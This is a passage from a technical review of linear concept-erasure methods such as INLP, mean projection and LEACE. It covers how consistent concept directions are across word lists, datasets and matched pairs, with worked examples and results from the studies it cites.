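INLP looked better on some other measures. It raised the edited vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it only to 0.385. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed that most of the increase came after INLP had already removed nearly all the linear gender information. When they applied 34 random projections after a single mean projection, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average. Random projections alone raised it to 0.447. The improvement therefore came mostly from having fewer dimensions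 rather than from removing gender.

On the biographies, where both methods were applied within each occupation, the results were mixed. With BERT vectors, mean projection kept slightly more accuracy at predicting profession (75.2% against 74.7%), but INLP left a smaller gap between the sexes (0.065 against 0.083). With simple word counts, mean projection reduced the gap to 0.001, while INLP left a gap of 0.111.

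Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, made the comparison on BERT's own task of predicting words. They erased grammatical properties from the model and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before the edit, it did so 94.1% of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

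| Property erased | INLP | Random control | Mean projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP used 779 projections for grammatical relations, more than the 768 coordinates in a standard BERT vector, while mean projection and LEACE used 41. For the first two properties, random deletion did more damage than INLP, so INLP's result gives no evidence that BERT was using those properties. For the other two methods, random deletion had almost no effect, so the drop is easier to attribute to the erased property. All three methods reduced the accuracy of linear probes to roughly that of always guessing the most common label, although INLP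 went slightly lower on the first two properties.

INLP's results also varied between studies. In the original experiment on detailed part of speech, Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy was 12.3% after INLP and 56.5% after random deletion, which would suggest that BERT uses the property. The attempt to reproduce the experiment needed more projections, and accuracy was lower after random deletion than after INLP.

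Mean projection is sensitive to outliers. Imagine 100 men at (−1, 0), 99 women at (1, 0) and one woman at (1, 50). The outlier moves the women's mean to (1, 0.5), so mean projection deletes the direction (2, 0.5). The means are then equal and gender is linearly guarded, but the 99 women are still at one point and the men at another, and a threshold between them classifies 199 of the 200 people correctly. LEACE has the same problem because it also makes the means equal. A maximum-margin probe depends on the points near the boundary, so this outlier would not affect it, but a few unusual people close to the boundary could change its direction.

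Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest finding and removing outliers before computing the means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing each mean with a *Tukey median*, a point chosen to maximize the smallest number of the group's points in any half-space containing it. They prove that after projecting out the line between the two medians, any linear classifier makes at least a certain number of errors. This guarantee is weak in high dimensions. For two groups of 7,500 words with 300 coordinates each, it ensures only 25 errors. The median also takes a lot of computation in that many dimensions, so they used only mean projection in their experiments.

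## Do different word lists and datasets for one concept give the same subspace?

Different word lists and datasets for one concept usually give related directions, but rarely the same one. Some of the disagreement is sampling error, which shrinks with more examples. The rest comes from real differences between the lists or datasets, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

Even moderate disagreement matters for erasure. If two directions meet at an angle θ, projecting out one leaves a fraction sin θ of the other's length. At a cosine of 0.80, sin θ is 0.60, so an eraser fitted to one word list would leave 60% of the distance between the other list's group means.

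### A gender direction from ten word pairs

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News and ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as *she* and *he*, *mother* and *father*, and *Mary* and *John*. The ten difference vectors are not parallel, as they would be if gender were a single fixed direction, because the pairs have different associations, some words have other senses (*man* is also a verb), and word counts in any finite corpus are noisy.

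Some pairs also capture gender better than others. Crowd workers listed words they considered gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and the researchers classified each word by which member of a pair it was closer to. Accuracy ranged from 75% for *Mary* and *John* to 93% for *herself* and *himself*. For words the workers linked to gender only by stereotype, the least accurate pair was *female* and *male*, also at 75%.

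To combine the pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They subtracted each pair's midpoint from both of its words, which leaves half the difference between them, pointing one way for one word and the opposite way for the other. Over all pairs this gives the matrix

C = ¼ Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

where dᵢ is the difference between the two words of pair i. The gender direction is the unit vector g that makes gᵀCg as large as possible. In other words, the differences have the largest total squared length along g. This direction explained far more of the variance than any other, and far more than the top direction of ten random vectors did. Bolukbasi and colleagues then projected it out of words that should be neutral, such as *nurse*.

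Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, proved that this procedure is principal component analysis on the centred word vectors. They also built nonlinear versions, which removed gender bias no better than the linear one. A linear subspace therefore seems adequate for word vectors, but these results don't show which words should define it.

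### Pronouns, names and longer lists

*On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) derived a gender direction in GloVe vectors from *he* and *she* alone. That direction had a cosine of 0.80 with one learned from male and female names, and 0.76 with the one from Bolukbasi's word pairs. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) compared names with gendered word pairs directly and found a similar value, 0.809. It warns that pairing names is imprecise, because two names are not opposites in the way that *he* and *she* are.

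These values are far above chance. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) drew 100,000 random sets of four words and compared the difference between two of them with the difference between the other two. The cosine averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The lists clearly share something, but deleting the *he*–*she* direction would still leave 60% of the names direction and 65% of the word-pair direction.

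Agreement was lower for nationality and religion, where words do not come in natural pairs. Dev and colleagues used eight words for each concept and took the directions along which those words varied most. For nationality, the top direction had a cosine of only 0.56 with the top direction from the full list, even though the eight words came from that list. For religion, the cosine was 0.72.

The eight-word nationality direction was still useful. Dev and colleagues tested it on sentence pairs such as "The evil person crashed a car" and "The French person crashed a car", using 32 other nationality words. The correct answer for each pair is "neutral", because neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. A model answered correctly for 76.0% of the pairs at first, and for 88.7% after they deleted the direction and retrained the model. A direction that matches only partly can therefore weaken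 an association a good deal, but we can't expect it to remove the concept.

The choice of word pair also affects measurements of the bias that remains. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* applied four measures of gender bias to 320 professions, using ten word pairs. The results changed with the pair and when a profession was made plural. A word and its plural could even be scored as biased in opposite directions, although their vectors were similar. This can happen when a word lies close to zero on the gender direction, where a small shift changes the sign.

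### The choice, pairing and similarity of seed words

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected seed words (another name for proxy words) from earlier studies and found that the seeds contain social biases and linguistic features that can affect measurements. In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same 178 seed sets from eighteen highly cited papers. They trained word vectors on *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia and Goodreads reviews of two genres of books, using 20 resampled versions of each collection.

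Word sets with the same name were not interchangeable. Van der Togt and colleagues measured how close the sets that different papers called "female" were to *unpleasantness*, and the results varied greatly. The words in the original sets came from many sources, including psychology studies, crowd workers, dictionaries and government lists of names and occupations. The government lists tended to reflect the United States.

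Pairing matters too, but only for some methods. Suppose the first coordinate of a word vector is gender and the second separates family words from royal ones:

| Female word | Vector | Male word | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *she* | (1, 0) | *he* | (−1, 0) |
| *mother* | (1, 3) | *father* | (−1, 3) |
| *queen* | (1, −3) | *king* | (−1, −3) |

With the natural pairs, every difference is (2, 0), and principal component analysis returns the gender axis. If *she* is instead paired with *father*, *mother* with *king*, and *queen* with *he*, the differences become (2, −3), (2, 6) and (2, −3). Their squared components sum to 12 along the gender axis and 54 along the family–royalty axis, and the cross terms cancel, so the method returns the family–royalty axis. An eraser that used this axis would leave gender untouched. Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because the difference between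 the female and male means is (2, 0) however the words are paired.

Shuffling real gender pairs had a milder effect. Van der Togt and colleagues still found gendered words at the ends of the resulting direction, but it no longer separated female words from male ones, and the two highest words on it were *she* and *his*. The first component also usually explained less of the variance than with the unshuffled pairs.

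Seed sets that resemble each other tend to define a poor direction, since the difference between them is small. To test this, van der Togt and colleagues sorted the whole vocabulary along each direction and compared the average ranks of the two sets. Sets with similar meanings were less well separated in all four collections. Lists of Black and White names were separated especially poorly, partly because some names were on both lists. The share of variance explained by the first component was a less dependable guide. As the sets became more similar, it fell in the Wikipedia and newspaper vectors but barely changed or rose slightly in the Goodreads ones.

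Erasure methods for text-to-image models usually take a prompt word as the target and change the model so that the word no longer produces the object. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested five such methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion. For objects such as "cat", an image classifier recognised the target in 8–42% of images after erasure, down from 86.5%. For paraphrases such as "kitten", the figure was still 20–68%, down from 90.2%. For similar objects that should have survived, such as "tiger", it fell from 85.0% to 64–83%. Listing similar objects as concepts to keep reduced this damage, but the erased object began to reappear. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found that after a broad word such as "vehicle" was erased, narrower words such as "car" bypassed the erasure in more than 80%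 of cases. It also found that concepts close to the target suffered the most damage.

### Nouns and verbs

Even when the labels are undisputed, the erased direction can depend on which examples are labelled. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied how BERT chooses between verb forms such as *goes* and *go* when the verb is blanked out. They fitted INLP separately on the vectors of nouns, visible verbs and blanked-out verbs, each labelled singular or plural.

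Erasing number at the subject noun made BERT worse at choosing the verb form when the eraser was fitted on nouns, but not when it was fitted on verbs. At the position of the missing verb, the verb eraser made BERT worse at this task, while the noun eraser had no effect. These results also make it unlikely that INLP was damaging the vectors in general.

The probes' weights fit this account. In the first six layers, the noun and verb probes pointed in roughly opposite directions, and in later layers they were mostly at right angles. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together still predicted number almost perfectly, so high accuracy on a mixed dataset doesn't show that the model has a single direction for number.

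Fitting the eraser on the mixed dataset doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a model places equal numbers of singular and plural nouns and verbs at these points:

| Word | X | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Singular noun | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Plural verb | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Singular verb | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The sum of the coordinates is positive for every plural word and negative for every singular one. The plural mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the singular mean is (−0.5, −0.5), so mean projection deletes the direction (1, 1). LEACE gives the same result, because the coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Number is now linearly guarded over the whole dataset, but anyone who knows a word's part of speech can still read its number without error. If the nouns and verbs had used exactly opposite directions, the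 plural and singular means would have coincided, and neither method would have deleted anything.

In Lasri and colleagues' experiment, the eraser fitted on the mixed set affected the choice of verb form when they applied it to the noun, but had little effect when they applied it at the position of the missing verb.

### Two collections of photographs

The lowest agreement comes from image models. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, trained linear classifiers to detect 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", in the activations of a scene-recognition network. They trained one set of classifiers on ADE20k and another on Pascal, two collections of photographs with labelled objects, and compared the resulting concept vectors.

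| Concept | AUROC, ADE20k | AUROC, Pascal | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Box | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.086 |
| Pole | 0.890 | 0.793 | 0.059 |
| Bag | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.006 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |

AUROC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over all 32 concepts, the average AUROC was 0.920 for the ADE20k vectors and 0.881 for the Pascal vectors, so both sets detected the concepts well. But the average cosine between the two sets was about 0.08, which means they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

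Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. A rare concept also gives an imprecise vector, because a concept with a frequency of 1% would have only about 60 examples in the Pascal training images. These vectors are classifier weights, which can change with background variation even when the difference in means stays the same. The figure of 0.08 may therefore overstate how much a mean-based eraser would change between collections.

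In an application to skin cancer images, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that changing the negative examples, which lack the concept, could also substantially change the meaning of a concept vector. Using synthetic images, they showed that the vector can encode the concept's position. For example, if all the striped objects in the positive examples are on the right, the vector can represent "stripes on the right" instead of stripes in general.

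### Evidence for a stable direction

Some directions do seem specific to their concept. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) used INLP to find eight directions for grammatical number in BERT. It then pushed the vectors through zero to the opposite side of this subspace, rather than only deleting the subspace, which should turn singular into plural. Doing this at every position in the eighth layer lowered BERT's accuracy at choosing between *is* and *are* from 91.7% to 15.4%.

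They then applied the same edit to words other than nouns and verbs, which have no grammatical number, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. When they instead edited these words along eight random directions, BERT's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts words) rose by a factor of 52.8 on average. The number subspace therefore seems to contain little information that BERT uses to predict other words, which is evidence that INLP did not pick up many unrelated features.

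This doesn't show that one subspace captures number everywhere. All the sentences followed one template, with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. In the last three layers, directions fitted at the subject's position had no effect. When Hao and Linzen fitted them at the verb's position instead, accuracy in the final layer fell to 7.6%. This agrees with Lasri and colleagues' finding that an eraser has to be fitted on the kind of vector it will edit.

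The largest test of stability covers 1,036 concepts. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had two language models write pairs of stories that share a setting but contrast a concept with its opposite, such as honesty with deception. For each concept they collected 1,000 stories per side, in five languages and ten genres. They fed the stories to other language models and took the difference between the two sides' mean activations as the concept's direction. When they split each concept's stories in half and computed a direction from each half, the median cosine between the two directions was 0.994–0.995, depending on the model.

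The vector for a concept depends partly on what the concept is contrasted with. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that a vector for "calm" largely follows a general axis from negative to positive feeling when it is measured against the average of many other emotions, most of them negative. It is more specific when measured against "anxious".

### How sampling error shrinks

He and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much of a concept survives because the eraser's direction comes from a finite sample. Rescale the representation so that each coordinate has variance 1 within each group. Let δ be the true difference between the group means and δ̂ = δ + ξ the estimate from n examples, of which a share p have the label 1. Each coordinate of the error ξ has variance

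1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p))

Projecting out δ̂ leaves nothing of δ̂ itself. What is left of δ is therefore minus the part of ξ that lies at right angles to δ̂. If δ is long compared with ξ, the squared distance remaining between the true means is about

(d − 1)/(np(1 − p))

where d is the number of coordinates. It grows with the dimension and shrinks with the sample size, but doesn't depend on how strongly the model represents the concept. He and colleagues also convert it into an AUROC for a linear attacker who knows the remaining direction. A real attacker would have to estimate that direction, so they treat the value only as a rough upper reference. For vectors of 768 numbers, the formulas give:

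| Examples | Distance left, 50% labelled 1 | AUROC | Distance left, 10% labelled 1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 0.89 | 2.92 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

An eraser fitted on a thousand examples can still leave the group means 1.75 standard deviations apart. The number of examples in the rarer group matters most. The same problem can therefore arise when people fit an eraser separately within each task group, because one label may have very few examples there, as with chest tubes among patients without a collapsed lung.

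The story vectors follow the same pattern. In a space with many dimensions, two independent errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to δ. The cosine between two estimates from N stories per side is then about

1/(1 + s/N)

where s measures how much the stories vary compared with the strength of the concept. With 8 stories per side, Scherbakov and colleagues measured cosines of 0.39–0.47, which put s between about 9 and 12.5. The formula then predicts 0.91–0.93 for 128 stories, which is what they found. (Keeping each story together with its matched opposite made the directions converge faster, as in the comparison of halves.)

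Detection needs much less data than erasure. Vectors estimated from only 8 stories per side separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93. But if two such estimates have a cosine of 0.43 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.66 with the true direction, and deleting either one would leave about 75% of the true difference.

Some concepts also need more stories than others before their directions converge. Convergence was slower when the stories on the two sides used similar words, as they did for truthfulness and lying. This resembles the result for similar seed sets. But people can't always add more seed words, because a language has only so many pairs like *she* and *he*.

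### Differences that remain with more data

Scherbakov and colleagues also left out one language, genre or story-writing model at a time. They computed a vector from the remaining stories, tested it on the omitted group, and compared it with a vector computed from that group alone. The last column below shows what share of the omitted group's own vector would remain after projecting out the vector from the other stories. This share is derived from the cosines, since the experiment did not involve erasure.

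| Group left out | Median AUROC | Median cosine | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 | 28–32% |
| A genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 | 39–41% |
| A story-writing model | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 | 49–50% |

The vectors detect the concepts almost perfectly in stories of a kind they were not fitted on. The result is less encouraging for erasure, because erasing a direction learned from one model's stories would leave half of the direction learned from the other's. Sampling error explains little of this, since the formula for matched stories gives cosines of 0.96 or more at these sample sizes.

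How a story was presented to the model mattered less. Scherbakov and colleagues compared five formats, such as the bare text and the same text as a chatbot's reply, and the average cosines between the directions from different formats ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. Directions for how a response is written, such as verbosity, changed the most, while those for emotional or physical contrasts, such as comforting and tormenting, hardly changed.

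The two kinds of error can be put into one formula. Suppose the difference in means has length D in both the old dataset and the new one, but the two differences meet at an angle θ. After an eraser fitted on the old dataset, the squared distance between the new group means is about

D² sin²θ + cos²θ · (d − 1)/(np(1 − p))

With D = 4, a cosine of 0.87 and balanced groups of 768-dimensional vectors, the second term falls from 2.3 with 1,000 examples to 0.02 with 100,000. Adding more examples from the old dataset does not change the first term, which stays at 3.9.

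A simple way to tell the two apart is to split each dataset in half. If the two halves of each dataset give nearly the same direction but different datasets give different directions, more data of the same kind won't make the directions match. One remedy is to fit a direction on each dataset and delete all of those directions, which makes the group means equal within every dataset used. In the example with nouns and verbs, this removes number from both, but it also removes everything else in the plane. The group means may still differ in a dataset that was left out.

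## Do matched pairs isolate a concept better than labelled groups?

Matched pairs keep unrelated features out of the erased direction better than labelled groups do, but they are worse at capturing the whole concept. Subtraction cancels everything the two inputs share, including any part of the concept that whoever wrote the pair forgot to change.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) uses the term "counterfactual pair" for two inputs that differ only in the concept. "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse" nearly meet this definition.

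### How matched features cancel

Suppose that switching the concept on adds a vector a to the representation, and that each unit of some other feature n, such as topic, adds a vector b. The two members of pair i then differ by

xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ = a + (nᵢ⁺ − nᵢ⁻) b

and the average over all pairs is

a + (n̄⁺ − n̄⁻) b

where n̄⁺ and n̄⁻ are the averages of the feature on the two sides. If the members of each pair have the same n, the second term is zero and only the concept is left. If they don't, b stays in the average, in proportion to the gap between the two sides.

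In the 1,000 biographies with a gender coordinate g and a profession coordinate p, the gap in p is 1.2, so the means differ by (2, 1.2). Now suppose someone rewrites every biography with the opposite gender and keeps both versions. The 2,000 texts contain 500 of each combination, the means differ by (2, 0), and LEACE deletes the gender coordinate alone. Joint balancing gave the same result, but it needed a profession label. Rewriting doesn't, and it also cancels the length of the biography and anything else that it leaves alone. It can even supply male nurses when the original data have none. (As with balancing, the guarantee covers only the new collection.)

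As with the seed words, the pairing itself doesn't affect the mean difference. The benefit comes from having the same content on both sides.

Matching also removes differences that arise by chance. If a feature unrelated to the concept is +1 or −1 equally often, its averages in two random samples of 100 texts will typically differ by about 0.14. The averages are equal across 100 pairs matched on that feature.

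*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) also shows that an ideal eraser, which removes the concept completely and keeps everything else, sends a text and its counterfactual to the same point. LEACE doesn't do this when fitted to the original biographies, since it puts female nurses at 0.4 and male nurses at 1.6. When fitted to the rewritten collection, it puts both at 1.

### From steering to erasure

Most experiments on contaminated contrasts concern steering, which adds a vector to a model's representations while it generates text or images. These experiments are relevant to erasure because the steering vector is usually the same difference of means that an eraser deletes.

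Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, make the link exact. In its erasing mode, steering projects out the steering vector s, scaled to length 1:

f(x) = x − ⟨x, s⟩ s

They prove that this is the same as LEACE when the representations have mean zero and are whitened. The matrix S in the LEACE formula is then the identity, so LEACE subtracts only the projection of x onto the cross-covariance, which points along s.

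Real activations rarely meet these conditions, and when they don't, the operation is mean projection. If the steering vector contains an unwanted feature, adding the vector also adds that feature to the output, and erasing the vector also removes part of that feature.

### Contrasts that contain something else

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately contaminated a contrast with topic. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the examples into five clusters by topic. They built two datasets of the same size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single cluster. They steered with each concept's mean minus the average of all the concepts' means. A judge model rated the generated text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance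 to the instruction.

The combined score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed data. The vector from the skewed data had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. When the researchers used the known topic labels to remove that direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, so the topic accounts for the drop.

An eraser that deleted the skewed vector would remove almost half the length of the topic direction. If the concept's true direction is at right angles to the topic, the eraser would also leave at least 85% of the difference that the concept itself makes in unskewed data.

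Xenos and colleagues' remedy uses examples of other concepts instead of matched pairs. It finds directions along which the target concept's examples lie further from the common centre than the other concepts' examples do, and keeps only the part of the mean difference within those directions. With the skewed data, this filtered vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, 12% below its score on the natural mix. In a separate test, using 5–10 other concepts gave most of the benefit.

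The filter works because the other concepts' examples also vary in topic. If a feature varied only among the target's examples, the filter would keep it. Deleting the filtered vector would also leave the group means unequal in the skewed data, because the topic difference would remain. The filter therefore can't provide linear guardedness on that data.

In another case, the unwanted feature was the model's answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model recognised none of 4,957 contradictions because it always answered "entailment". They built a steering vector from the difference between its mean activations on problems it got right and problems it got wrong. Nearly all the problems it got right were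 entailments and nearly all those it got wrong were contradictions, so the contrast meant to capture good reasoning also separated the two labels.

Adding the vector only to contradiction problems raised accuracy to 100%, but adding it to 500 entailment problems of kinds that the model already solved lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. Using the first principal component instead of the mean difference gave 44.2%. The vector had its full effect when added only at the final answer word, and no effect when added only during the reasoning before the answer.

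An eraser fitted to this contrast would mostly delete the answer label. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the right and wrong answers by label, but that isn't possible for this model, since it never answered a contradiction correctly. They also suggest swapping the labels in the templates, or removing the directions that correspond to the answer words.

Paired data can have the same problem. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) uses contrasting prompts written by a language model to find directions in an image generator's text encoder. One example pairs a "young woman" with an "old man". When the old people in the prompts were mostly men, steering towards old age also changed the person's gender. The paper illustrates this with images but does not measure the effect. By the formula above, if 90% of the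 "old" prompts and 50% of the "young" ones described men, the age direction would contain 0.4 times the difference between men and women.

To fix this, they prompt the language model for balanced pairs, such as "young person" and "old person", and average only the vectors of the words that express the concept, here "young" and "old". Averaging only those vectors helps less if the encoder mixes information from neighbouring words into them.

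### Differences that every pair shares

Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair but keeps any difference that all the pairs share. Unintended shared differences are a particular risk when one template or one language model produces every pair.

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs per concept. A language model supplied the subjects, and a fixed template turned them into sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". Both sentences in a pair have the same subject, so it cancels. But "happy" and "sad" also differ in spelling, frequency and their other uses, and adding more subjects can't remove those differences.

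Zeng and colleagues' main experiment is a good check for this problem, although they designed it for another purpose. They took vectors computed from text and added them to the image tokens of models that generate both text and images. A quirk of the sentence template shouldn't help produce a happier picture. In one model, UniAR, text vectors had on average 84% of the effect on images that image vectors had, and image vectors had 74% of the effect on text that text vectors had. These directions must therefore contain more than quirks of wording. The results were weaker for some concepts. Left versus right failed in most settings, and size vectors computed from images had only about a third of the usual effect on text.

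Transfer can also show that a direction covers more than its label describes. A vector for formal versus colloquial language made the models draw more formal clothes and rooms, so erasing it might remove more than a style of writing.

If pairs from one source share a regularity, testing on more pairs from that source won't reveal it. In *What are They Thinking? (2026)*, one language model wrote all the examples from one prompt, and the paper warns that test accuracy may therefore be misleading. It also says that the researchers checked only a few samples to see whether the pairs followed their templates.

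*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity? (2026)* gives an example in which the concept was whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from ordinary use. The usual contrast is between benchmark questions and casual requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Even after the researchers matched the lengths and removed giveaways such as an "Answer:" field, probes reached nearly 100% by using the format. To fix this, the researchers rewrote the prompts so that both purposes appeared in both formats, and pooled all four combinations.

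Features that are the same in both halves of a pair can still affect the direction by changing how the model processes the pair. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 behaviours of a Llama model from the same questions in seven prompt formats. Some formats included the answer, and some added instructions or worked examples. The cosines between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so deleting one format's direction would leave between 51% and nearly all of the length of another's vector. Scherbakov and colleagues found far more agreement between formats for their stories. One reason Braun gives is that a model processes a prompt differently when it is about to choose an answer than when the prompt already contains one.

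Unlike labelled groups, matched pairs let us check whether the individual differences point the same way. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours where they did. But the differences can also point the same way because every pair differs in something besides the concept. In formats that added an instruction and left the answer open, vectors from only ten pairs already agreed closely, with cosines above 0.95 for most behaviours, yet these formats didn't steer better than the others.

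### What the pairs leave out

Suppose gender appears in two coordinates, one for pronouns and one for first names, so women are at (1, 1) and men at (−1, −1). Someone rewrites each biography by swapping the pronouns but not the names, which puts the rewritten men at (1, −1) and the rewritten women at (−1, 1). The mean is then (1, 0) for biographies with female pronouns and (−1, 0) for those with male pronouns, so the eraser deletes only the pronoun coordinate. A linear probe can still identify everyone's gender in the original biographies from their names.

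Labelled groups do better in this example. The original means for women and men differ by (2, 2), and deleting that direction leaves both groups at the same point. Subtracting one side of each matched pair from the other cancels whatever the two sides share, which includes unrelated features and any part of the concept we forgot to change.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed this problem for classifiers. In their example, a caption mentions two children eating pizza. An editor turns the true statement "The two children are eating something" into a false one by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier trained on such pairs learns to rely on verbs, and may fail to detect that a statement about three children is false.

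They also proved that, in a linear model, training on the pairs can be worse than training on the original data if the edits change only some of the features that reliably indicate the label. The model also has features that only happen to accompany the label. When all variances equal 1 and both kinds of feature are equally strong, this happens if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the reliable features' squared strength.

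They then trained classifiers on people's edits to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. Each training set had 1,400 examples and one type of edit. The table shows accuracy on test examples with the same type of edit or a different one.

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
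| Ordinary examples, no edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on one narrow type of edit helped with that type and hurt with the others. Training on a broader type, the replacement of whole phrases, generalised better. Joshi and He also found that the edits strengthened two existing shortcuts in the data, which link the label to negation words and to the overlap between the two sentences. People who write pairs by hand can therefore introduce regularities too.

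The gap in an eraser's coverage has the same cause as the gap in a classifier's. For the biographies, Saillenfest made the reference counterfactuals with rule-based word swaps and measured success on a short list of pronouns and titles, such as "he", "her" and "mrs". That list leaves out first names and words like "mother".

In the same experiment, the difference between labelled groups was a poor substitute for real rewriting. Saillenfest shifted the vectors of 628 short biographies by the difference between the group means and turned the results back into text. Only 46% of the listed gender words had the intended gender, compared with 98% when the vectors came from properly rewritten biographies. A more complex method that matches the two groups' whole distributions reached 85%, and a linear approximation of it reached 92%, but both changed much more of the remaining text. Adding the same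 vector to every biography therefore fails to switch most of the gender words, although another linear edit can.

### When exact pairs do not exist

Zeng and colleagues note that minimal pairs are much harder to make for images than for text. They generated a neutral image and asked an editing model to change it in opposite directions, for example to make the person happier and sadder. Because both images in the pair are edited, any general traces of editing should cancel, which they wouldn't if an original were compared with an edited version. They inspected every pair and redid the failures, which were fewer than 5%. They used other editing models for size, depth and position because the first was less reliable for these.

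People can usually match existing photographs only approximately. A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, and hardly any two images match in all such respects. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore take equal numbers of images with each value of the concept and match them one to one to minimize the total distance between the matched representations.

This helps them test whether the individual differences point the same way. It doesn't help an eraser based on means, because every one-to-one matching that keeps all the images gives the same mean difference. Changing the direction would require dropping the images without a close match or giving them less weight. The distances are also an imperfect guide to which images match, because they include the concept itself and give more weight to whatever the model represents strongly.

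A common substitute for language models has a similar limit. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors (2025)* describes subtracting the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that show a behaviour. If a share p of the dataset shows it, the result is

μ₁ − μ = (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

which is the ordinary difference between the groups, made shorter. An eraser that deletes this direction deletes the same correlated features as before.

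Even exact pairs might not give one direction for all images. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image models on the change from 2 to 3 in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Every model had a consistent direction within each kind of image, but the direction carried over from one kind to another better than chance in only 46.9% of cases. The figure was 18.3% for dry and wet objects and 81.7% for ancient and modern ones. An eraser fitted to pairs of digits may therefore leave the difference between 2 and 3 intact in pictures of hands.

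### The advice to use counterfactual pairs

Kumar and colleagues showed that INLP and adversarial removal can damage task features, and recommended counterfactual pairs as a more promising approach. They suggest training the classifier to give both members of each pair the same representation, and argue that good pairs protect the task features because those features don't differ within a pair. They add that the variety of the pairs and their coverage of the concept limit how well the removal works.

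The cancellation calculation supports the first part of this advice, and Joshi and He's experiments show that the caveat is serious. None of these experiments compared an eraser fitted to matched pairs with one fitted to labelled groups of the same size, so it is still unknown how much matched pairs improve erasure.

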